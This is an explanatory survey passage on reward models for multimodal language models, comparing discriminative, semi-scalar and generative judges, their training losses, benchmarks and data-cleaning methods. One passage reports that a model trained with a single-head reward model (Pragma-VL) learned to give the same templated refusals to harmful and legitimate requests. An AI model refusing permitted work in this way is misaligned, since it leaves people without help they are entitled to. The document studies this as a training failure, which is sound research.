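# Generative, semi-scalar and discriminative reward models: interpretability, cost and dependence on critique quality

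## What a reward model does and how it is tested

A reward model is trained to estimate how good people would find a language model's answer to a prompt. Developers use these estimates to train language models or to pick the best of several answers. Reward models come in three designs. A discriminative reward model outputs only a number. A generative one writes its judgment as text. A semi-scalar one first writes a critique of the answer's strengths and faults, then computes a number from the prompt, the answer and the critique. The designs differ in cost, accuracy and how much they reveal about the reasons for a judgment. Which design judges best is least settled for multimodal models, which take images or video as well as text.

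Such a judge is needed for reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model writes many answers, each answer receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. People could supply the scores, but they are far too slow. Ranking answers to about 30,000 prompts for *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) took more than 50 annotators two months, and a single question with long answers took over eight minutes on average. Expert annotators are also expensive. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) offered annotators $250 an hour to check answers in general topics, mathematics and 30 college subjects. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, rates human feedback as high in quality but hard to extend across domains and tasks.

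Developers can collect human judgments once, train a model to predict them, and then use the model instead of asking people again. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, define reward models as learned functions that predict scores reflecting human preferences or the quality of work on a task. Some tasks don't need a reward model because a short program can check the answer, for example by comparing a sum with the known result or running code against its tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that such checkers depend on a reference answer or a precise specification. A description of a photograph can't be checked this way, because many different descriptions are acceptable.

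Besides supplying scores for reinforcement learning, a reward model can label new training data in place of human annotators. It can also be used after training, and *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists uses both during and after training for multimodal models. The usual method after training is best-of-N, in which the language model generates N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged, whereas training on the scores changes it, so a fault in the reward model can become a lasting fault in the language model.

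All three designs start from a language model, which reads and writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words). As the model reads, it computes an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. An output layer called the language-modelling head turns that state into a probability for every possible next token, and the model writes a sentence by repeating this step for each token. A reward head is a much smaller output layer that turns the internal state into a single number. A discriminative reward model replaces the language-modelling head with a reward head, a generative one keeps only the language-modelling head, and a semi-scalar one has both.

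### Learning from preference pairs

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). Comparing answers means annotators don't have to agree on what a score like seven out of ten means. Rankings of several answers can also be split into pairs, with four ranked answers yielding six pairs. Ties yield none, so the *MM-RLHF* annotators wrote a correct answer when all answers to a prompt were equally poor, and added errors to some when all were equally good.

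The labels are noisy. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on accuracy for some older preference test sets at 60 to 70%, because annotators disagree with one another. Many developers now take labels from a stronger AI model because it is cheaper, but Pan and colleagues warn that AI judges tend to favour their own output and that the order of the answers tends to affect their choices.

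To turn pairs into scores, most reward models with a reward head rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write r_chosen and r_rejected for the scores of the two answers. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers the chosen one:

```
P(chosen beats rejected) = exp(r_chosen) / (exp(r_chosen) + exp(r_rejected))
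                         = sigmoid(r_chosen - r_rejected)

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(-z))
```

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the chosen answer scores 1.2 points higher, exp(-1.2) is about 0.30, and the probability is 1/1.30, or about 0.77. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5.

Training minimises the loss, a measure of error, which is the negative logarithm of this probability averaged over all pairs:

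```
loss = -log sigmoid(r_chosen - r_rejected)
```

The loss is 0.26 when the reward model scores the preferred response 1.2 higher than the rejected one, and 1.46 when it scores it 1.2 lower. The gradient is also more than three times as large in the second case. Pairs that the model already separates well therefore contribute little, and training concentrates on the ones it gets wrong.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. Adding a different constant for each prompt has no effect either, because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt. A score of 3.1 therefore has no meaning on its own, and an answer that scores 3.1 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 2.4 on another. For two answers to the same prompt, a gap of 1.2 always corresponds to a probability of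 roughly 77% that the higher-scoring answer is preferred.

Lambert and colleagues saw the effect in practice, since few of the models they examined produced scores centred on zero. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an optional penalty on the squared sum of the two scores, which pulls them towards opposite sides of zero. Best-of-N does not need this penalty, because adding the same amount to every score does not change which answer scores highest. Training methods such as GRPO do not need it either, because they measure each answer's score relative to the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

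*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes pointwise judging, which gives each answer its own score, from pairwise judging, which picks the better of two answers. Discriminative models typically learn from pairs but score answers one at a time. Generative models can judge either way. The one that Liu and colleagues built writes a critique and then a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each answer, however many there are.

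A pairwise judge cannot rate a lone answer, and it needs an extra procedure to rank more than two. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 judgments, and a knockout takes seven, while a pointwise judge needs eight scores. Pairwise judging also introduces position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first (or second). But comparing two answers side by side can reveal a small difference that scoring them separately would miss.

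### One photograph, three kinds of output

Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen table with only a bowl of oranges and a blue mug on it, and the prompt asks what is on the table. Answer 1 is "A bowl of oranges and a blue mug." Answer 2 is "A sunlit breakfast table holds a ceramic bowl of ripe oranges, a blue mug and a folded newspaper." Answer 1 is the chosen answer and answer 2 is the rejected one because there is no newspaper on the table.

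The pair is easy for anyone who looks at the picture, but a judge that relies on the prose alone will probably prefer answer 2. Researchers call the invented newspaper a hallucination. Such errors are also common in test material. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) sorts 895 of its pairs by type of error, and 531 of these involve an error about whether an object is in the image.

A reward model that judges this pair correctly might produce the following (the numbers are invented):

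- **Discriminative:** 2.3 for answer 1 and 1.1 for answer 2, with no other output. The gap of 1.2 corresponds to a 77% chance that a person prefers answer 1.
- **Semi-scalar:** for answer 1, "Names both objects and adds nothing false", then 2.6. For answer 2, "Vivid, but there is no newspaper on the table", then -0.7.
- **Generative, judging pairwise:** "Answer 2 mentions a newspaper that the photograph does not show. Answer 1 is accurate", then the verdict "1".

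Generative output varies considerably in length. According to Zhang and colleagues' *BaseReward*, the judge behind the multimodal model Seed-1.5-VL outputs only "1" or "2". A reader learns no more from that digit than from a score. R1-Reward, another generative reward model, writes its reasoning between one pair of tags and then puts the digit between a second pair.

Papers name the three designs in different ways, and some discuss only one or two of them.

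| Source | Discriminative | Semi-scalar | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and colleagues, *RewardBench* | classifier | – | generative model, LLM-as-a-judge |
| Li and colleagues, *VL-RewardBench* | – | – | vision-language generative reward model |
| Yasunaga and colleagues, *Multimodal RewardBench* | regression-based | – | model-as-a-judge |
| Zhang and colleagues, *MM-RLHF* | standard, traditional | critique-based | – |
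| Liu and colleagues, *Inference-Time Scaling* | scalar | semi-scalar | generative |
| Wu, *Sailing by the Stars* | scalar | semi-scalar | generative |
| Zhang and colleagues, *BaseReward* | naive | critic-based | generative |
| Liu and colleagues, *Enhancing LLM Reasoning* | discriminative | – | generative |
| Zhang and colleagues, *DT2IT-MRM* | discriminative | semi-scalar | generative |

### The benchmarks

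A benchmark for reward models is a set of preference pairs with labels that its makers trust. Testers give the reward model each pair without the label and count how often it picks the answer that the label marks as better.

RewardBench, from the Allen Institute for AI, set the pattern for testing reward models on text. The model scores the two answers in each pair separately and is correct if it gives the chosen one the higher score. The core set has 2,985 pairs in four sections: ordinary chat, hard chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning, which covers code and mathematics. Lambert and colleagues looked for pairs in which one answer is worse for a subtle but checkable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact. In some of the code pairs, the answers differ by only a token or two. A fifth section, made up of older test sets, counts half as much as each of the others. *RewardBench 2* (Malik,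 Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with new human prompts, on which models score about 20 points lower on average.

For images and video, three benchmarks carry most of the published comparisons.

VL-RewardBench has 1,250 pairs according to its original paper, while *DT2IT-MRM*, by Zhang and colleagues, puts the number at 1,247. Of the original pairs, 749 concern hallucination, 318 reasoning and 183 general requests. To make the hallucination and general parts hard, Li and colleagues had four small multimodal models judge each pair in a large candidate pool three times, with the answers in random order. They kept only the pairs that every model misjudged in most of its attempts. Human checks for wrong or ambiguous labels then cut these 3,785 pairs to 932. In the main test, a generative judge evaluates each pair five times, again with the answers in random order, and the majority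 verdict counts.

Multimodal RewardBench is the largest, with 5,211 pairs in six areas: general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short questions about images. The public release has 4,711 because the licence of one source, a collection of hateful memes, does not allow redistribution of its 500 pairs. Yasunaga and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers when they built the set, and they ask the judge to end its reply with A or B. They describe no repeated runs or voting.

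The memes missing from the public version were among the hardest items for the judges in the original paper, so the same judge scores slightly higher on the public version than on the full set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 72.0% on the full set and would score about 73.2% without the memes.

MM-RLHF-RewardBench is much smaller, with 170 pairs covering multiple-choice questions, long and short answers, safety, and video. Zhang and colleagues drew them at random from the human rankings in their *MM-RLHF* dataset. Each prompt has several ranked answers, so it contributes several pairs.

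### Reading the scores

The basic metric is accuracy (Acc), the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the chosen answer. Guessing gives 50%. Overall accuracy counts every pair equally, while macro accuracy averages the section scores, so a small section counts as much as a large one. On VL-RewardBench, where hallucination pairs make up 60% of the set, Qwen2-VL-7B gets 19.1% of those pairs and 51.1% of the reasoning pairs right. Its overall accuracy is 28.3% and its macro accuracy is 33.9%.

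MM-RLHF-RewardBench adds a stricter metric, Acc+, the share of prompts for which the judge ranks every pair correctly. If a judge gets five of the six pairs right on a prompt with four ranked answers, it earns five sixths of the credit under Acc and none under Acc+. A judge that scored the four answers at random would rank them all correctly once in 24 tries on average, well below the 50% expected by chance on a single pair.

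Acc+ is a coarse measure on so small a set. The published scores are multiples of a tenth in four categories and of a sixth in safety, so there are probably 46 prompts in all, and one prompt shifts Acc+ by about two points. For a judge with an Acc of 85% on 170 pairs, the sampling error would be about five points either way if the pairs were independent. It is somewhat larger because some pairs share a prompt. The same calculation for the 4,711 pairs of Multimodal RewardBench gives about one point.

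Scores well below 50% are worse than random guessing. Position bias cannot explain them, because a judge that always picks the first answer scores about 50% when the order is random. The low scores come partly from how the test makers chose the pairs. VL-RewardBench consists largely of pairs that small models misjudged, and Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the four models that did the filtering, so its score of 28.3% results largely from this selection. When Li and colleagues drew pairs at random from the same mix of tasks, Google's Gemini models scored above 95%.

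Majority voting can make a weak judge even less accurate. If a judge has a 40% chance of getting a given pair right on each try, the majority of five independent tries is right only 32% of the time. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that several open models did worse with five votes than with one.

A judge can also be consistently wrong about one kind of question. In one subset of Multimodal RewardBench, the questions are about a person in an image, for instance whether that person is rich or poor. The correct answer is "unclear", and the rejected answer is one of the two options. Several open models choose the rejected answer more often than the correct one, and the weakest, LLaVA-1.5-13B, gets 20% right.

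A generative judge may also fail to pick a winner, either by giving both answers the same score or by never reaching a verdict. RewardBench does not count a tie as a win, because the chosen answer has to score higher. A judge that tied on half the pairs and guessed on the rest would therefore get about 25%. Ties or missing verdicts may explain the 24% that Zhang and colleagues report in *MM-RLHF* for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a general multimodal model not trained as a judge, on pairs not selected for difficulty. This is a guess, because they do not break down the model's errors.

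The multimodal protocols are weak in how they handle unreadable replies. Li and colleagues leave out replies without a readable score in one side comparison, but neither they nor Yasunaga and colleagues give a rule when describing their main tests. The problem hardly ever arises with discriminative models, because a reward head always returns a number and two answers almost never get the same one. A low score for a generative judge can therefore reflect badly formatted replies as well as poor judgment.

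## Discriminative reward models: a number from a single reading

A discriminative reward model turns a prompt, an image and one answer into a score in a single forward pass, which is one run of the input through the network's layers. In the kitchen table example, an image-processing network called a vision encoder cuts the photograph into small patches and converts them into visual tokens, which the language model handles like text tokens. The model then receives the visual tokens, the question and answer 1 as one sequence. Each layer updates the internal state at every position through attention, which lets one position draw on information from others.

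In most language models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. At the word "oranges" in answer 1, the model can use the photograph and the question but not the later mention of the blue mug. Only the last token can draw on the whole answer, so developers usually attach the reward head there. Averaging the states of all the answer's tokens works about as well. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports average accuracies on six multimodal benchmarks of 64.8% with the last token and 64.6% with averaging.

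The head then computes the score r from the final state h:

```
linear head:     r = w · h + b
two-layer head:  r = w2 · SiLU(W1 h + b1) + b2

where SiLU(z) = z × sigmoid(z)
```

A linear head multiplies each entry of h by a learned weight and adds up the results. A two-layer head first computes intermediate values and passes them through an activation function, here SiLU, which lets the effect of one feature depend on another. In the four-billion-parameter model that Yang and colleagues built, h has 2,560 entries and the head computes 1,024 intermediate values. The head therefore has about 2.6 million weights, less than 0.1% of the model's total.

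Developers usually train the language model along with the head, so the internal states change to suit the task. But the states already hold much of the needed information before this training. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) left the language model unchanged and trained only a linear head, with 2,048 weights in the smallest version. Each training pair set an image caption from the web against a copy that was usually wrong in one detail, such as a blue fence in place of a red one. With a 32-billion-parameter language model, the head scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o as a generative judge. The last layer was never the best place to attach the head. In a four-billion-parameter model, moving it six layers down raised accuracy by 5.8 points on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench. The top layers prepare the prediction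 of the next token, which may leave less room for other information.

A discriminative model has only one pass, so it must evaluate the answer within a fixed number of layers. For answer 2, it has to compare the mention of a newspaper with the visual tokens, detect the mismatch, weigh it against the livelier prose and carry the result into the final state. A generative judge can write "there is no newspaper" and use that sentence in everything it writes next. A discriminative model writes no intermediate text, so it can't work out its own solution to a mathematics problem in writing and compare it with the answer. Its score also doesn't show which consideration determined it.

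The same input also yields the same number every time. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) collected 100 scores for one answer from the discriminative model ArmoRM, and all 100 were identical. Such a score therefore can't show whether people disagree about an answer. Equal scores for two answers could mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half the people strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other.

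### Head, loss and training data

Zhang and colleagues' *BaseReward* contains the most detailed published experiments on how to build a discriminative multimodal reward model. After comparing the three designs, Zhang and colleagues settled on this one for its simplicity and low cost, then varied its parts one at a time. They started from the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and about 200,000 preference pairs. Their results for the head, in per cent, were:

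| Reward head | VL-RewardBench, overall | VL-RewardBench, hallucination | MM-RLHF-RewardBench, Acc | MM-RLHF-RewardBench, Acc+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer (linear) | 71.2 | 67.4 | 87.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 layers, no activation | 71.7 | 68.8 | 90.0 | 71.7 |
| 2 layers, Tanh | 74.8 | 76.7 | 90.1 | 76.1 |
| 2 layers, SiLU | 76.5 | 79.7 | 92.9 | 80.4 |
| 3 layers, SiLU | 71.4 | 67.2 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| 4 layers, SiLU | 69.1 | 63.4 | 88.2 | 73.9 |
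| 5 layers, SiLU | 73.5 | 73.2 | 88.8 | 73.9 |

The two-layer SiLU head beats the linear one by 5.3 points on VL-RewardBench, and most of the gain is on hallucination pairs. It's unclear how much of this gain would appear again if the experiment were repeated. Two layers without an activation function can compute only what a single linear layer can, yet the two differ by 2.9 points on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. On VL-RewardBench, five layers do better than three, and three better than four, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of depth. The overall scores also don't quite match the section scores. Weighting the sections of VL-RewardBench by size gives about 68.4% for the linear head, not the published 71.2%, but 76.6% for the SiLU head, which is close to the published score.

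Other teams have found less of a difference. In a similar test, Yang and colleagues got an average of 64.8% with SiLU and 64.0% with a linear head. Tanh had the lowest average of the six heads they tried but the best score on VL-RewardBench. The reward model in Zhang and colleagues' *DT2IT-MRM* has a plain linear head and scores 83.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 82.2% for the finished BaseReward model. This shows that a model with a linear head can score high, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the head, because the DT2IT-MRM model also has a newer base model and different data.

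Neither of two common additions to the training procedure helped BaseReward. One was the penalty that pulls the two scores in a pair towards opposite sides of zero. Accuracy generally fell as Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 0.1. A possible reason is that the penalty conflicts with the ranking when a prompt has more than two ranked answers. With three answers, the penalty vanishes only if the scores in every pair sum to zero, which requires all three scores to be zero.

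The other addition, length normalisation, divides each score by the logarithm of the answer's length to counter a bias towards long answers. It brought no improvement. The correction penalises length only when scores are positive. A score of 2 shrinks to 0.43 for an answer of 100 tokens and to 0.33 for one of 400, but a score of -2 becomes -0.43 and -0.33, which favours the longer answer. Scores can be negative because the Bradley-Terry loss leaves the zero point arbitrary.

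The choice of data mattered far more. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of 11 datasets, six of them text-only. The model trained on Olmo-2, a set of 378,000 text-only pairs, scored 80.0% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench and 71.4% on Multimodal RewardBench. The model trained on MMPR, a multimodal set of two million pairs, scored 64.1% and 69.8%. But on the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench, which require checking the image, the Olmo-2 model scored 57.6% and the MMPR model 95.5%.

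Zhang and colleagues conclude that text-only data improve multimodal judging, and credit the large amount of safety and mathematics material in them. Their experiment shows that a model can learn much of multimodal judging from text alone, but because it tested each dataset separately, it doesn't show what text-only pairs add to a multimodal set. Adding multimodal pairs to the text-only ones did not improve the judging of text, and text-only language models of similar size judged text better. No dataset helped much with code, where the best result was 57.2%.

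### What the pairs can teach by mistake

The training loss falls whenever the model learns a feature that separates chosen from rejected answers, even if the feature is unrelated to quality. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained discriminative models on three multimodal datasets and tested each model on all three. The models averaged 91.4% accuracy on new pairs from the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on pairs from the other two. The model trained on a dataset called POVID scored 100% on new POVID pairs but as low as 47.8% on the other datasets, below the 50% expected from guessing.

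Removing the images from both training and testing lowered the models' scores on familiar data by only 1.2 points, while removing them just for testing lowered scores by 2.8 points. So on familiar data, the models could pick the chosen answer almost as well without the image.

POVID shows how this happens. Its rejected answers are correct answers with hallucinations inserted, and the inserted details often have nothing to do with the question. A model can learn that surplus description marks a bad answer. It would then correctly reject the answer about the sunlit breakfast table and the folded newspaper, but it would also reject that answer if the newspaper were really there. Length is a similar clue, though it points in opposite directions in different datasets. The chosen answer is the longer one in 67.8% of the pairs in RLHF-V but in only 31.5% of those in POVID. Length can't be the only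 clue, because text-only models remained highly accurate on familiar data even after Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test pairs.

Their remedy uses a text-only reward model to detect pairs where the text alone is probably misleading. Pairs that this model misjudges get more weight when the full model is trained. This raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data from 68.1% to 78.5%. Some of the misjudged pairs will have wrong labels, though, and the method gives these more weight too.

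A good benchmark score doesn't rule out shortcuts. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues trained two heads on different parts of the same collection of altered captions. The heads scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench. On VL-RewardBench, the second head did better on the hallucination pairs (78.4% against 72.0%) and the first did better on the reasoning pairs (63.4% against 56.8%). On the safety pairs of Multimodal RewardBench, one training recipe led to 99.8% with a small base model and 18.7% with a larger one, because the two models' scores had opposite relationships with answer length. A high score on those pairs may therefore be weak evidence of safety.

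Such faults matter more once a language model trains on the scores. *Pragma-VL* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to balance safety and helpfulness, using scores from a reward model with a single head. The model learned to give the same templated refusals to harmful and legitimate requests, and its results fell far below the original model's. A reward model with several heads in parallel worked much better.

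### Better pairs and cleaner labels

A reward model can also use an answer's author as a shortcut. For the *MM-RLHF* dataset, a fixed group of models wrote the answers and people ranked them. The stronger models won more often, so their habits of phrasing tend to go with the label "chosen", and a reward model can learn to recognise them. In an extreme case from *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, a head trained to prefer captions by people over captions by a language model got only 36% on Multimodal RewardBench.

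In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues try to remove this clue when they build the pairs. For each prompt, they pick one model at random from a pool of six and have it write all the candidate answers, so that good and bad answers share a style. GPT-5.2 then scores the candidates side by side on six criteria, using a reference answer. If all the candidates are poor, a randomly selected proprietary model writes a better one using the reference answer. If all are good, the original model answers again from a noisy version of the image, which tends to produce mistakes. Finally, to guard against position bias in the side-by-side scores, GPT-5.2 scores each answer on its own, and they keep only the pairs ranked in the same order both times.

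They also made pairs from human judgments of AI-generated images. For these pairs, the reward model receives two images and the text prompt used to generate them, and the two "answers" are statements about which image is better.

Most of the work went into cleaning five public datasets. A group of reward models first estimates how reliable each pair's label is. Among the pairs where the group disagrees with the label, the team flips the labels of the half with the strongest disagreement. The team's own reward model then checks every pair. Pairs where it agrees with the label stay, and the rest go to several multimodal models, which judge each pair in both orders and vote. The team removes pairs that end in a tie. It then retrains the reward model on the result, uses the improved model to clean the training set again, and repeats the procedure with further datasets.

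The next table shows how accuracy, in per cent, changed as Zhang and colleagues added each step. "Overall" pools the 6,128 pairs from the three benchmarks, and 77% of those pairs come from Multimodal RewardBench.

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates scored side by side | 355,000 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.1 |
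| + better or worse answers where all were alike | 405,000 | 75.6 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 76.9 |
| + separate scoring, keeping pairs that agree | 337,000 | 77.7 | 78.8 | 81.2 | 78.7 |
| + pairs about generated images | 470,000 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 84.7 | 79.4 |
| + five public datasets, uncleaned | 942,000 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 92.9 | 75.5 |
| + five public datasets, cleaned | 929,000 | 83.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 | 80.5 |

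Better pair construction raised overall accuracy from 76.1% to 78.7%, with the largest increase coming from discarding pairs on which the two rounds of scoring disagreed. This gain doesn't show whether drawing each prompt's candidates from a single model reduces style bias, because the 76.1% run already did so. Zhang and colleagues report no run with candidates from different models. A comparison with 50,000 pairs from *MM-RLHF* provides indirect evidence. A model trained on those pairs scored 94.7% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, which comes from the same collection of rankings, but 51.2% on VL-RewardBench. Training on 50,000 of the new pairs gave scores of 77.1% and 75.9%, respectively. A style shortcut could explain this pattern, but so could some other peculiarity of the *MM-RLHF* data.

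Doubling the training set with uncleaned public data lowered overall accuracy from 79.4% to 75.5%, and cleaning the same data raised it to 80.5%. The cleaned set is only 13,000 pairs smaller than the uncleaned one, so most of the improvement probably comes from corrected labels rather than deleted pairs. The measured harm depends on the averaging method. With uncleaned data, a plain average of the three benchmarks rose from 81.0% to 81.7%, because the score on MM-RLHF-RewardBench rose by eight points. Compared with leaving the public data out, adding the cleaned data raised the score on VL-RewardBench by 4.4 points but did not improve it on Multimodal RewardBench.

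The cleaning can miss a wrong label when the reward model is wrong for the same reason, such as a shared bias toward a certain style. A pair that passes the first vote stays in the set if the reward model agrees with its label, and no other model checks it again.

### Scoring several answers together

Yang and colleagues score all N answers together rather than one at a time. They put the prompt, the image and the answers into one sequence, with a separator token between answers. The model processes the sequence once, and the head computes each answer's score from the state at that answer's last token. This also avoids processing the image again for every answer.

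Training uses a loss that extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two answers:

```
loss = -log( exp(r_best) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + ... + exp(r_N)) )
```

With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. With more, it trains the model to score the best answer above all the others at once, without using the order among the rest. A loss that uses the full ranking scored slightly lower, 63.8% against 64.8%.

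Attention lets the model compare each answer only with the ones before it. If the plain answer about the oranges and the mug comes first and the one with the newspaper second, the state at the end of the second answer can reflect that the first mentions no newspaper, but the first answer's state can't reflect anything about the second. With four answers, the model can compare the last with the other three but has to score the first on its own.

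The reward model, built on the four-billion-parameter Molmo2-4B and trained on 436,000 samples, averaged 71.2% on six benchmarks. GPT-5, the best proprietary judge in the comparison, averaged 69.5%. Two of the six benchmarks are new ones by the same team. In both, the judge has to pick the best of four answers, so guessing gives 25%. The model scored 62.5% on the image benchmark and 50.7% on the video benchmark.

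To isolate the effect of joint scoring, Yang and colleagues trained joint and separate versions on the same 73,000 samples. With Molmo2-4B, joint scoring averaged 64.8% and separate scoring 54.0%. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the averages were 65.1% and 63.0%, but separate scoring did better on all three established image benchmarks, for instance by 67.4% to 63.6% on VL-RewardBench. Joint scoring led on the two benchmarks with four answers, by nine points on images and seven on video. It seems to help most when there are several answers, and how much it helps with pairs depends on the base model.

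Scoring answers separately, unlike scoring them jointly, ensures that their order can't affect the result. Yang and colleagues shuffled the answers during training so that the model would not come to favour a position. That removes any reason to prefer, say, the first answer in general, but it doesn't ensure that a particular set of answers gets the same scores in every order, and they report no test of this.

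Results from a related method suggest the effect could be large. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) had language models grade several candidates in one prompt and tried ten random orders for each set. In a test on ranking answers, the order determined whether the top choice was right for 65.4% of the prompts. This figure doesn't apply directly to Yang and colleagues' model, because the models tested had no special training for the task and their scores came from the probabilities of grade tokens instead of a reward head. They also trained models with a penalty for scores that changed with the order, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Averaging the scores over several orders also helps, but each extra order requires another pass through the model.

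## Generative reward models: a judgment written as text

A generative reward model needs no reward head, so any multimodal model that follows instructions can serve as one. Its output can be a single token or several hundred words that end in a verdict.

### How much the judge writes

Verdict-token scoring, which goes back to *Generative Verifiers*, doesn't require the model to write an explanation. In that paper, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to check solutions to mathematics problems by answering "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability that the next token is "Yes". Training is ordinary next-token prediction, with "Yes" as the target after a correct solution and "No" after a wrong one. For a preference pair, the tokens can be "1" and "2" instead.

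Without written reasoning, such a judge is close to a discriminative model. The language-modelling head typically has a set of weights w for every token and multiplies it by the final internal state h. If only the two verdict tokens count, the probability of "Yes" is:

```
P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) = sigmoid(w_Yes · h - w_No · h)
                          = sigmoid((w_Yes - w_No) · h)
```

This is a linear reward head followed by a sigmoid. Its weights start from what the model already learned about the words "Yes" and "No", whereas a new reward head's weights have to be learned from scratch.

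According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the Seed-1.5-VL judge, which outputs only such a token, was more robust than a Bradley-Terry reward model. The report attributes this to comparing the answers directly and using token probabilities.

Other judges add a short critique. *LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a multimodal model on 113,000 judgments, about 73,000 of them pointwise. In one pointwise example, the model comments on a description of a toy train and ends with "Final Score: 85". In pairwise examples, the verdict comes before the explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced the verdict. GPT-4o wrote the explanations in the pairwise training data after people or GPT-4V had already settled the preferences.

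*Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) introduces UnifiedReward, which judges generated images and videos as well as answers about images and videos. Its pairwise verdicts take the form "response X is better than response Y". It learned to explain these verdicts only from the source datasets that included explanations.

Fast-thinking judges decide at once or after a short comment, while slow-thinking judges first write long reasoning. R1-Reward and UnifiedReward-Think, a successor to UnifiedReward, are slow-thinking. UnifiedReward-Think scores each answer on several criteria, adds up the scores and then names the winner.

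For the photograph of the kitchen table, the variants might produce the following (again invented):

- **Verdict token:** "1", with a probability of 0.90.
- **Short critique:** "Response 1 is better than response 2. Response 2 mentions a newspaper that is not in the image."
- **Long reasoning:** "The photograph shows a table with a bowl of oranges and a blue mug. Answer 1 names both and adds nothing. Accuracy 10, completeness 10, clarity 9, total 29. Answer 2 also names both and is more vivid, but it mentions a folded newspaper. Checking the table again: there is nothing beside the bowl and the mug. Accuracy 4, completeness 10, clarity 9, total 23. Answer 1 is better." Then the verdict "1".

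An example from Zhang and colleagues shows the benefit of writing out a check before scoring. In the problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, and the solution counts only one. A discriminative model gave the solution a score of 0.999. A generative model that recalculated the price step by step gave it 0.0015, averaged over several written checks. When this kind of judge picked among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of grade-school problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%.

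### Three ways to train the judge

The cheapest method is to skip training, describe the task in a prompt and rely on what the model can already do. Zhang and colleagues found that this typically works less well than a trained judge on reasoning tasks.

The next step is fine-tuning on written judgments. People rarely write enough of these, so a stronger model usually writes them, and developers keep the ones whose verdict matches the label. This filter is weak because a random guess between two verdicts passes half the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave a correct reference solution to the model that wrote their training judgments, which made errors easier to find.

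In reinforcement learning, the judge writes several judgments of the same pair, and each one earns a reward if its verdict matches the human label. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of its group:

```
advantage = (reward - group mean) / group standard deviation
```

If six of eight judgments are right and rewards are 1 or 0, each right judgment has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of -1.73. Training makes the tokens of the right judgments more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so developers look for pairs the model sometimes gets wrong.

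Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, combined these methods to build UnifiedReward-Think. UnifiedReward first imitated about 5,000 judgments by GPT-4o, all of them about generated images. It then wrote judgments for a much larger set of pairs and trained on those with the right verdict. The pairs it got wrong went into reinforcement learning. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench changed as follows, in per cent:

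| Training so far | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Macro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 76.5 | 58.1 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| + imitating GPT-4o | 76.0 | 56.7 | 65.2 | 66.0 |
| + its own correct judgments | 77.6 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 69.3 |
| + reinforcement learning | 78.1 | 72.7 | 66.0 | 72.3 |

Imitation taught the model the format but didn't improve its accuracy. Nearly all the later gain was on hallucination pairs. Accuracy on reasoning pairs, where long reasoning might be expected to help most, rose by less than a point. The finished model also scored 71.3% when it gave its verdict without writing any reasoning, so most of the benefit came from the training and little from the text written while judging. Reinforcement learning on verdicts without reasoning reached only 67.4%, but that run apparently also skipped the middle stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect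 of reasoning.

### R1-Reward: keeping reinforcement learning stable

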